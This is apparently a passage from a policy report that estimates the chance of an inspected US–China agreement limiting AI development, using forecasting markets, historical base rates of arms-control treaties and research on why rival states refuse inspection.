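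The 3–15% estimate has no explicit deadline, but in the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted, so most of the probability must be for a deal in the next few years. The range is low, given that it comes from people who have spent a year working out how such a deal could succeed and presumably did not want to make it look hopeless.

Plan A goes much further than the test requires. It calls for declarations and equipment changes covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and it eventually includes every country that matters to AI. Friedman thinks a credible process would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and he treats Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. A modest agreement on checking large declared data centres might pass the test without resembling Plan A, so someone could consistently give Plan A a 5% chance of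 happening and the test a 10% chance of being met.

### Prediction markets and a new AI body

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. Its question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% in March 2026, with nine traders. It covers a halt, or a strict limit on computation or ability, by the end of 2033. The restriction has to be binding or enforced, so promises alone don't count.

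The market's criteria are stricter than those of the Metaculus questions in one way, because a treaty that only monitored development would not count, but they do not require China to take part. A US-led coalition could meet them by adopting a moratorium and committing to enforce it against others, with sanctions and the possibility of stronger measures. Inspections are one of several acceptable forms of enforcement, and coordinated national policies can take the place of a treaty. The 23% therefore covers an outcome that might happen because the United States and China had failed to agree.

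A second market, Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?*, uses Anestrand's scenarios. In May 2026 it gave a 34% chance to a US–China treaty involving chip mechanisms by 2030, more than twice his 15%. A non-binding treaty would count, and so would an agreement only to develop the hardware. The market's higher figure adds very little to his estimate, because only three people had traded and one person's bet could determine it.

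Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* is about whether the two governments will jointly commit to a specific shared method of testing AI systems by the end of 2027. The page showed a price of 25%, which could be mistaken for a forecast, but nobody had traded, so it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. An automated system had written the question in April 2026 and estimated the probability at 7%.

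The 7% forecast is more informative, though it predates the new dialogue. Bessent has since said that comparing test methods is one of the American aims, so the chance may have risen. But the question's criteria exclude vague promises and mutual recognition of separate national tests. Shared tests would require far less of either government than admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres. If even shared tests were unlikely by the end of 2027, a verified treaty three years later would need relations to improve quickly.

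The largest group of forecasters considered a less demanding outcome, the creation of an international AI safety organization in which at least three G7 members (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) participate. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* stood at 35% in July 2026, with 86 forecasters. The year before, it was at 46.4% in a listing alongside Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025). Forecasters listed American opposition to international oversight as one factor that makes a new body less likely, and AI-related disasters as one that could force cooperation.

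An organisation focused on AI safety could count even if neither the United States nor China joined. For example, Britain, France and Canada could found a research body or a small secretariat for the Manchester Compact. Forecasters still thought it more likely than not that no such organisation would exist by 2029. This doesn't put a strict upper limit on the chance of a US–China treaty, which might create no organisation, but it does make the old forecasts of 35% for a signed treaty by 2030 look too high.

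The Forecasting Research Institute, RAND and Good Judgment all gather forecasts from experienced or trained forecasters, but none of them appears to have published anything on a US–China AI treaty. The AI question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was about domestic legislation, and forecasters gave a 1% chance that the United States would enact a law substantively regulating AI before 2026.

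### Whether the numbers mean anything

All these forecasts concern something that has never happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this kind of forecast in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write about human extinction caused by AI, but much of their argument could apply to forecasts of a treaty.

The essay argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class, because animal extinctions and industrial accidents are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is deduction from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate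 the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves the third way, the forecaster's own judgment, which the essay describes as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

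Forecasters usually defend their forecasts by pointing to their track records. Someone who has been right about past elections and wars may deserve to be believed about the next one, even without a full explanation. Metaculus and similar sites score each forecast once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a score means little by itself, since anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise. Scores are more informative when they compare people on the same questions.

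Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records have been "invaluable" for geopolitical events, but deny that forecasting skill carries over to extinction. They also argue that someone could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without it being detectable from their Brier score. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and another did the same but never went below 1%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing that the first was better.

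These objections apply much less to a treaty than to extinction, because a treaty is a geopolitical event that can be compared with past negotiations between rivals. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying superforecasters, makes a similar argument about Greece leaving the euro, which had no exact precedent but belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. The choice of class matters, and people can still disagree about it, but they can use evidence to argue for their choice.

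The statistical point is also much weaker here, because the probabilities are not tiny. If a forecaster gave 16% to a hundred similar events whose true probability was 6%, about six would happen instead of sixteen, and the mistake would be fairly obvious. But nobody has a hundred similar treaties to forecast. If there is no treaty by 2030, a forecast of 16% will get a Brier score of 0.026 and a forecast of 6% will get 0.004, a difference too small to show which forecaster had better judgment.

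There is also less evidence that the treaty forecasts are reliable than Metaculus' overall record suggests. That record comes from its whole community over many questions, and Astral Codex Ten reports that its professional forecasters do considerably better than that community. The treaty forecasts come from a couple of dozen volunteers, whose few resolved forecasts were correct but easy. In late 2024 they gave a 1% chance to a treaty by the start of 2025. A separate group of 11 on Metaculus was also correct in giving 1% to a US–China AI treaty in a short-term question.

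The objection is stronger for 2040 than for 2030. The outcome by 2030 depends largely on familiar factors like elections, trade disputes and the time it takes to ratify a treaty. The outcome by 2040 also depends on how powerful AI has become and what governments have learned from their experience with it. There is no reference class for that, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts also applies to much of the 2040 forecast, which nobody will be able to score for another 14 years.

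They are mainly concerned, though, about governments restricting people's freedom because of a number nobody can explain, and they don't object to academic forecasting. A rough estimate of the chance of a treaty doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and it can help someone decide how much to spend on verification research or on plans for a world without an agreement.

Forecasts without numbers also rely on guesswork. An analyst who calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" could mean 1% or 10%. If the chance of a treaty by 2030 is 10%, it would be sensible to have the inspection equipment ready, but at 1%, planning for one would be close to a waste of time.

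## How often states have accepted inspected arms limits

We can estimate the chance of an AI treaty without relying on intuitions about AI by counting how often rival states have accepted arms limits with inspections, dividing by the number of years, and assuming that the rate continues. The hard part is deciding which past agreements resemble an AI treaty. Depending on that choice, the estimate for the next four years ranges from 5% to 94%.

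### The main treaties since 1945

The table covers the best-known agreements on the major powers' weapons. "First proposed" is the year in which a government first formally suggested limiting the same weapon or activity. Historians could defend other years for several of the agreements.

| Agreement | First proposed | Signed | In force | Verification | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
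| Partial Test Ban (no nuclear tests except underground) | 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | National technical means | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (no spread of nuclear weapons) | 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | Inspections, compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons | In force |
| SALT I interim agreement (freeze on missile launchers) | 1964 | May 1972 | October 1972 | National technical means | Expired in 1977 |
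| ABM Treaty (limits on missile defences) | 1964 | May 1972 | October 1972 | National technical means | Ended in 2002, when the US withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | None | In force |
| INF Treaty (no ground-launched medium-range missiles) | 1964 | December 1987 | June 1988 | On-site inspection | Ended in 2019, when the US withdrew |
| CFE Treaty (caps on tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe) | 1968 | November 1990 | November 1992 | On-site inspection | Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |
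| START I (cuts in long-range nuclear weapons) | 1964 | July 1991 | December 1994 | On-site inspection | Expired in 2009 |
| Open Skies (unarmed observation flights) | 1955 | March 1992 | January 2002 | Overflights | In force without the US or Russia |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | On-site inspection | In force |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (no nuclear tests at all) | 1954 | September 1996 | Never | Monitoring stations, with inspections only after entry into force | Not in force |
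| New START (lower caps on long-range nuclear weapons) | 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | On-site inspection | Expired in February 2026 |

Six of the twelve let rivals inspect one another or fly over one another's territory: INF, CFE, START I, Open Skies, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START. Inspectors also visit nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, do not have to admit them.

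All six date from 1987 or later, although governments had been proposing inspections for decades. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2019 study by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, lists many early refusals in its appendix. The Soviet Union turned down President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual observation flights in 1955, and in 1957 it rejected an inspected ban on nuclear tests and on the production of nuclear explosive material. A proposal for an inspected freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964. In 1959 the Soviet Union did accept inspections in Antarctica, where it had no forces to expose, but Coe and Vaynman find no agreement before the late 1980s in which it accepted them on its own territory.

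### What was left by the end of 2026

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, the Biden administration extended it for five years in 2021 without conditions, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on Russia's newer weapons. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

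The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired, but there would have been no inspections to verify this. No inspected treaty has replaced New START.

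Of the six inspected agreements, only the Chemical Weapons Convention still binds the United States, Russia and China. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) already referred to the collapse of the Cold War arms control regime two years before New START ended. The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force but still has no inspectors. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article on regulating made-to-order DNA, describes the convention as a legal foundation for new duties but predicts that governments will have difficulty agreeing on any.

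A treaty can also stay in force while one side breaks it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States detected a Russian breach and publicly accused Russia in 2014, but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. A count of treaties therefore includes some that, by the end, restrained one side more than the other.

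### Turning six treaties into a probability

Six inspected agreements in the 80 years from 1947 to 2026 is 0.075 a year. If agreements arrive at random at a constant rate r, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − e^(−0.075 × 4) = 1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26% in the four years to the end of 2030

1 − e^(−0.075 × 14) = 1 − e^(−1.05) ≈ 65% in the fourteen years to the end of 2040

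Six events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.033 to 0.148 a year, which puts a range of 12% to 45% around the 26% estimate. The long gap since New START does little to narrow that range. At 0.075 a year, there would be a 29% chance of no new agreement between April 2010 and December 2026, so the gap could be due to chance rather than a fall in the rate.

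These figures are for signatures, but the AI agreement also has to enter into force. New START entered into force ten months after it was signed, and the INF Treaty took six months. START I took more than three years because the Soviet Union broke up after signing and its successor states had to join. Treaties with many parties can take even longer, and Open Skies took almost ten years. If an agreement between Washington and Beijing took as long as New START, they would have to sign it by the end of February 2030. That shortens the window to about 3.2 years and lowers the estimate from 26% to 21%.

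A more serious problem is that governments signed five of the six agreements in one cluster, between December 1987 and January 1993. One simple way to allow for this is to count how many past periods of a given length included a signature, instead of using an average rate. Between 1947 and 2026 there are 77 overlapping periods of four calendar years, and only 14 of them (18%) include a signature. For fourteen-year periods, the figure is 34 of 67 (51%). If the coming years resemble the time outside the cluster, which produced one agreement in about 75 years, the chance is only 5% by 2030 and 17% by 2040.

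So a forecaster has to ask whether a period like 1987–1993 is about to happen again. Today's unfriendly relations may not rule that out. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, dispute the view that such periods require friendly relations, and the ABM Treaty supports their case. President Nixon signed it in Moscow less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, while the Soviet Union was supplying North Vietnam with arms. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, uses the same treaty to show that governments can pursue disarmament, stability and their own advantage in a single negotiation, without having to stop competing first.

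Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, instead argues that rivals are more likely to sign when their leaders are unsure whether the other side will cheat. Leaders who are sure it will cheat sign nothing, and those who are sure it will cooperate have little need of a formal treaty. The chances rise when a leader who was 90% sure that the other side would cheat moves closer to 50%. An agreement might then bring real gains, which makes it worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the other side does cheat. Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside the rival country often causes this uncertainty.

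The last months of the INF negotiations fit the theory well. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had also been trying to work out Reagan's intentions. In memos from late 1986, they discussed his falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections.

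If Vaynman is right, a change of leader in Washington or Beijing would raise the chance of an inspected agreement even if the new leader were no friendlier than the old one. The next scheduled change is in January 2029. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and the INF Treaty entered into force 39 months later. An agreement that took as long after January 2029 would enter into force in April 2032, too late for the 2030 forecast but well before 2040.

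### Counting by weapon

The 26% also covers an agreement on any weapon, so a new treaty on nuclear warheads or drones would count. A better way to estimate the chance for one particular technology is to look at how often a weapon has come under inspection once somebody proposed limiting it.

Since 1945, rival states have accepted inspected limits on four kinds of weapon, and the Open Skies Treaty added a general right to observe each other's territory from the air. The waiting times in this table are differences between calendar years.

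| What came under inspection | First proposed | Talks that succeeded began | In force | Wait from proposal | Wait from start of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles | 1964 | 1980 | 1988 | 24 years | 8 years |
| Long-range nuclear weapons | 1964 | 1982 | 1994 | 30 years | 12 years |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 1968 | 1989 | 1992 | 24 years | 3 years |
| Chemical weapons | 1968 | 1980 | 1997 | 29 years | 17 years |
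| Territory, seen from the air | 1955 | 1990 | 2002 | 47 years | 12 years |

None of these agreements took less than 24 years from the first proposal. Calls for an international AI inspectorate became common in 2023, so the same interval would end in 2047. But most of the delay came before the successful talks began, and the median wait after that was 12 years. An AI agreement by 2040 would therefore be consistent with the record if the United States and China opened serious negotiations by about 2028. To finish by 2030, they would need to start almost immediately and match the speed of the treaty on conventional forces.

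The table leaves out the weapons that never came under inspection, which makes the record look better than it was. A full count would start with the dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, including those that nobody signed. A rough count can use three well-known failures. Governments have discussed a ban on biological weapons since 1968 and now have one, but it has no inspectors. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 and twice more in the 1980s. The proposal to stop making nuclear explosive material, which the Soviet Union rejected in 1957, still hasn't produced a treaty that covers the nuclear powers.

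These can go into the same calculation as the successes. The four weapons that came under inspection waited 24, 30, 24 and 29 years, or 107 in total. The three failures have waited 58, 48 and 69 years so far, or 175. That makes four successes in 282 "weapon-years":

4 ÷ 282 ≈ 0.014 a year

At that rate, a given weapon has about a 6% chance (90% interval 2–12%) of coming under inspection in the next four years and an 18% chance (7–37%) in the next fourteen. The estimates also depend on which failures are counted. Missile defences came under a treaty in 1972 but never under inspection, and including the 62 years they have gone without it since 1964 lowers the estimates to about 5% and 15%.

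### Quick talks after slow preparation

Some negotiations have been very fast. American, British and Soviet delegates met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten days later. New START took eleven months from the first round of talks to signature. People who think two determined leaders could settle an AI treaty in a year can cite both.

In each case, though, the negotiators began with most of the work done. Scientists from the two blocs had met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and the three governments had been negotiating since that autumn. According to Coe and Vaynman, the governments agreed in principle to inspections of suspected underground tests, but the Americans wanted more of them than the Soviets would allow. During the ten days in Moscow, the delegates left that dispute unresolved and excluded underground tests from the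 treaty. Each side could detect the other kinds of test with its own instruments.

Before New START, American and Russian inspectors had visited each other's bases for 15 years under START I. Both governments already had trained staff, agreed definitions and long lists of each other's missiles. The US Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, partly because this kind of treaty had been familiar to senators since the 1990s.

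The INF Treaty needed new monitoring equipment, and the Americans had begun work on it while relations with the Soviet Union were still very bad. In late 1983, just after the first round of talks broke down, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor the gates of a missile factory. Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site. Engineers also had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one made in the same factory with an identical first stage. They used an X-ray scanner that could check the size of the second stage without opening the canister. If the Pentagon had waited for the Soviet Union to accept inspections before commissioning this research, the treaty might have come years later.

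Talks on limiting conventional forces in Europe succeeded only when political conditions changed. NATO and the Soviet bloc negotiated over troop numbers in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. New talks then opened in the same city and produced the CFE Treaty in 20 months. Many of the diplomats already knew the subject well, but Gorbachev had also decided that he wanted a smaller army, and the Soviet bloc was breaking up during the talks.

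The chemical weapons talks lasted much longer. For years, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in principle but insisted that it be voluntary. Its position began to shift in the mid-1980s, and governments signed the convention in 1993, about 25 years after the first proposals.

Negotiators on AI would start much closer to where missile negotiators stood in 1983 than to where New START's did, because Washington and Beijing have no agreed definitions, lists or trained inspectors. Harack and colleagues call for five years of work, which is about as long as it took to get from the Pentagon's request to the INF Treaty's entry into force. An AI agreement could also be negotiated in ten days, but it would probably have to follow the Partial Test Ban and leave out whatever the two sides could not observe for themselves, which could easily include most of what happens inside a data centre.

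### How far the answer moves

The treaties discussed so far are a small, famous group. Vaynman's book defines arms control much more broadly and finds about 225 agreements since 1713, including demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Some of these agreements rely on self-reporting. Even under this broad definition, Vaynman calls arms control "relatively rare" and only somewhat more frequent than war between states.

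Coe and Vaynman reach a similar conclusion without giving a count. They call arms control "exceedingly rare" and estimate that the arms races in their three case studies account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, so states had a lot to gain from agreeing to spend less. Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity mainly to the risk that inspectors might learn more than whether a state is complying. They also note that most agreements date from after 1950, and suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping are the reason. If so, the rate of agreements in the 18th or 19th century is too low an estimate for today.

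The next table applies the same formula to different sets of past cases.

| Past cases | Record | Next 4 years | Next 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arms control agreement between any adversaries | 225 in 313 years | 94% | Over 99% |
| Inspected agreements between rivals | 6 in 80 years | 26% | 65% |
| Inspected agreements signed by Washington and Moscow alone | 3 in 80 years | 14% | 41% |
| Inspected agreements binding the US and China | 1 in 47 years | 8% | 26% |
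| One particular weapon coming under inspection | 4 in 282 weapon-years | 6% | 18% |
| Inspected agreements outside the 1987–1993 cluster | 1 in 75 years | 5% | 17% |

The 94% is useless for forecasting an AI agreement, because a deal between any two neighbours to demilitarise a strip of border would count. Since a correct use of the formula can produce such a figure, there is good reason to distrust a base rate that comes without a list of its cases.

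The American–Chinese figure covers the right parties and begins in 1979, when the two countries established diplomatic relations. But it depends on a single treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both joined along with most of the world. The Antarctic Treaty also binds both countries and allows inspections, though neither had weapons in Antarctica to give up. Counting it as a second case would almost double the estimates, to 16% and 45%. One or two cases are too few to support a forecast by themselves.

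The count by weapon is probably the best of these, since an AI agreement has to cover one particular technology and the count includes failures. Its estimates may be too high, because most of its successes come from negotiations between Washington and Moscow, which had decades of practice that Washington and Beijing lack. But they may also be too low, since those last two governments might take AI more seriously than they ever took anti-satellite weapons. The estimates, 6% and 18%, are close to the 6% and 13–20% that come from correcting the Metaculus forecasts for verification. This similarity is mildly reassuring, but each estimate rests on debatable choices, and forecasters on Metaculus may well have had the same treaties in mind.

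### AI as a commercial technology

Some people would say arms agreements are the wrong comparison for AI, because private companies build it and sell it to hospitals, banks and schools, and only a small part of its use is military. On this view, AI has more in common with chemicals, aircraft or telecommunications than with missiles, and should be compared with trade or environmental treaties, which states sign far more often.

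Trade treaties also seem to work better. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which drew on 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Most treaties had failed to produce their intended results, but those on trade and finance consistently succeeded. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that looked likely to make other kinds of treaty more effective. The four-part test doesn't require them, so an AI agreement might pass it and still change little.

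The review measures what treaties achieve once they exist, though, so it can't show that an AI treaty is more likely to be agreed. The United States and China signed a binding trade agreement in January 2020, which took effect a month later without a Senate vote. It contained purchase targets and a dispute procedure, but neither country had to let the other's inspectors into a sensitive site.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best environmental precedent. It binds both the United States and China, entered into force in under 16 months, and has phased out 98% of the substances that damage the ozone layer, according to the environmental site Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. The article describes treaties on greenhouse gases and biodiversity as weak. Parties to the protocol report their own production, and there are no international inspections of their factories. Scientists found in 2018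 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising again for about five years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because the gas escapes into air that anyone can sample. Training an AI model leaves no such trace, and taking five years to detect a violation would be far too slow.

States' willingness to limit a technology depends less on its main use than on whether a rival could turn it into a military advantage. Aircraft were a commercial technology between the world wars. According to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft, because factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Inspectors distinguished military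 from civilian aircraft in Germany, but only because Germany had lost the First World War and had to let them in.

The better precedents for inspecting a commercial technology are the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends inspectors into ordinary chemical plants, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sends them into civilian nuclear plants. Companies helped shape the chemical inspections to protect their trade secrets, and AI companies would want the same protection. Both treaties are already on the list of arms agreements, and both took more than a decade to bring into force, so giving them more weight as precedents for AI doesn't raise the estimate for 2030.

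A limit could also cover civilian and military uses alike. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made armoured forces easy to police but deprived every economy of cars and lorries. A ceiling on training runs would involve a milder form of the same trade-off. Inspectors would not need to know a model's purpose, but the ceiling would block medical models as readily as military ones.

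## Why states refuse inspection

Inspectors would need to get inside data centres to check a ceiling on training runs. Rival states have usually refused that kind of access. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that isn't cheating and doesn't plan to may refuse, because inspectors looking for one weapon can't help seeing other things.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Their argument goes like this:

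1. Two rivals would both gain from limiting a weapon, but each would gain more if it cheated while the other complied.
2. Each will comply only if the other has a good enough chance of catching it.
3. If satellites and spies don't provide that chance, the two states have to give each other access to factories, bases or records.
4. Access also reveals secrets that would help a rival in a war or an arms race.
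5. Neither side can credibly promise not to use what it learns.

An agreement must therefore give inspectors enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that the secrets they learn are worth more to the inspecting state than the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the states reach no agreement even though both would be better off with one.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose restraint is worth 10 to each of two states. A state that cheats and gets away with it receives 30, and a state that gets caught receives nothing, because the agreement collapses. If p is the chance of getting caught, a state will comply when:

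10 ≥ 30 × (1 − p)

So p has to be at least two-thirds. Each state could also abandon the agreement and exploit the secrets its inspectors have collected. It won't if those secrets are worth no more than 10.

| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of secrets exposed if the weapon is kept apart | Value of secrets exposed if it is mixed with other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
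| Scheduled visits to declared sites | 50% | 2 | 8 |
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | 70% | 6 | 14 |
| Any site at any time | 95% | 15 | 30 |

Short-notice visits catch enough cheating without exposing too many secrets, but only if each state keeps the weapon apart from its other work. When the two are mixed, scheduled visits catch too little cheating, and short-notice visits expose secrets worth 14, which is too much. No type of inspection meets both conditions, so both states give up a gain of 10.

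In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm, another might respond, and the two can bargain over how to share the savings. The most surprising result is that the temptation to cheat can't prevent an agreement by itself. Most of the difficulty comes from the other secrets that inspections would expose. If inspections exposed nothing except cheating, the two states in the example could allow visits to any site at any time, and an agreement would hold even if successful cheating were worth 200.

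Some of the secrets that inspections would expose are weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain's stocks of war material fell so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so.

Saddam Hussein's Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. They wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work. But he also lived in them, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. American officials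 could similarly mistake China's refusal to let inspectors into a data centre for evidence that it was violating an AI agreement.

### Telling uses apart

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much access inspectors need. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they came to check.

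| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | High since about 1970 | Low | Several treaties, some with inspections |
| Chemicals | Low | Low in the armed forces, high in industry | A ban with inspections that protect trade secrets |
| Pathogens and biotechnology | Low | High | A ban without inspectors |
| AI | Low | High and rising | No treaty |

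Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Of the 24 military technologies they studied, they put five in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement on any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention. In the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could settle such questions only by exposing sensitive American technology.

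A technology can become easier to inspect over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its missiles and its space rockets with the same boosters from the same sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the first missile treaties possible, while Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, AI could become easier to inspect if developers trained models on different chips from the ones that run them.

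The classification involves considerable judgment. Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals outside the dead zone because armed forces had few uses for chemical weapons, but they describe biological weapons as equally specialised. They also graded each technology knowing how negotiations over it had turned out, which could have influenced their grades.

They don't include AI among the 24, and their forecast that international controls on it will fail is about military applications. A ceiling on all large training runs would cover both military and civilian models, but AI would still be in the dead zone because inspectors would have to tell forbidden runs from permitted work in buildings full of other people's secrets.

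Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments instead agree on rules about behaviour, such as how a state may use AI, and watch for the effects. They accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Such an agreement would also fail the four-part test, because it would neither limit nor monitor development.

### Measuring missiles at the factory gate

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors would see under the same rule, including stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. This is good evidence that the fear was real, because the United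 States had to retreat from its own public demand.

From 1986 the Americans asked for much less. They wanted permanent access to a single Soviet missile factory, in Votkinsk, and offered a way to check its products from the gate. According to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. They could then measure the missile inside with an X-ray scanner, which identified its type but revealed nothing about its guidance system or warhead.

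Both governments had accepted the scanner in principle, but using it on real missiles caused a dispute. According to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, the two sides disagreed in March 1990 about whether the machine was ready, and a missile left the factory before they had settled the question. Negotiators from both countries then agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns, and FAS reports that the scanner was working by the end of the month.

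START I used similar methods for long-range weapons. Its annexes, also published by FAS, gave inspectors the right to confirm the numbers and types of the items it limited, and set separate rules for measuring missiles and using radiation detectors. Inspectors could do their job by counting and measuring because the treaty limited large objects that a factory finishes one at a time.

The INF talks succeeded partly because of better procedures and partly because Soviet leaders had come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The missiles hadn't changed, but the leaders now thought that exposing the armed forces would do less harm. This makes Coe and Vaynman's theory harder to use for forecasting, since outsiders may learn how severe a government considers the trade-off only after it has accepted or refused inspections.

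Both governments knew that the limits on access might let some violations go undetected. Vaynman and Volpe add that the treaty ended inspections after a set period to reduce the long-term risk of spying. The right to inspect had therefore expired years before the United States accused Russia of a breach, and The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia did not intend to let American inspectors look at the disputed missile.

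### The biological weapons protocol

Governments also tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators spent six and a half years on a protocol that would have made states declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

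*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued that visits to biological facilities would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and they changed often. Chemical inspections were easier because companies make the main ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants. The ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so the plants need recognisable equipment, and leaving a plant off a declaration would look suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. Inspectors would visit a small sample of an almost random list, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. This explains why chemical and biological inspections turned out differently more clearly than Vaynman and Volpe's measure of integration does.

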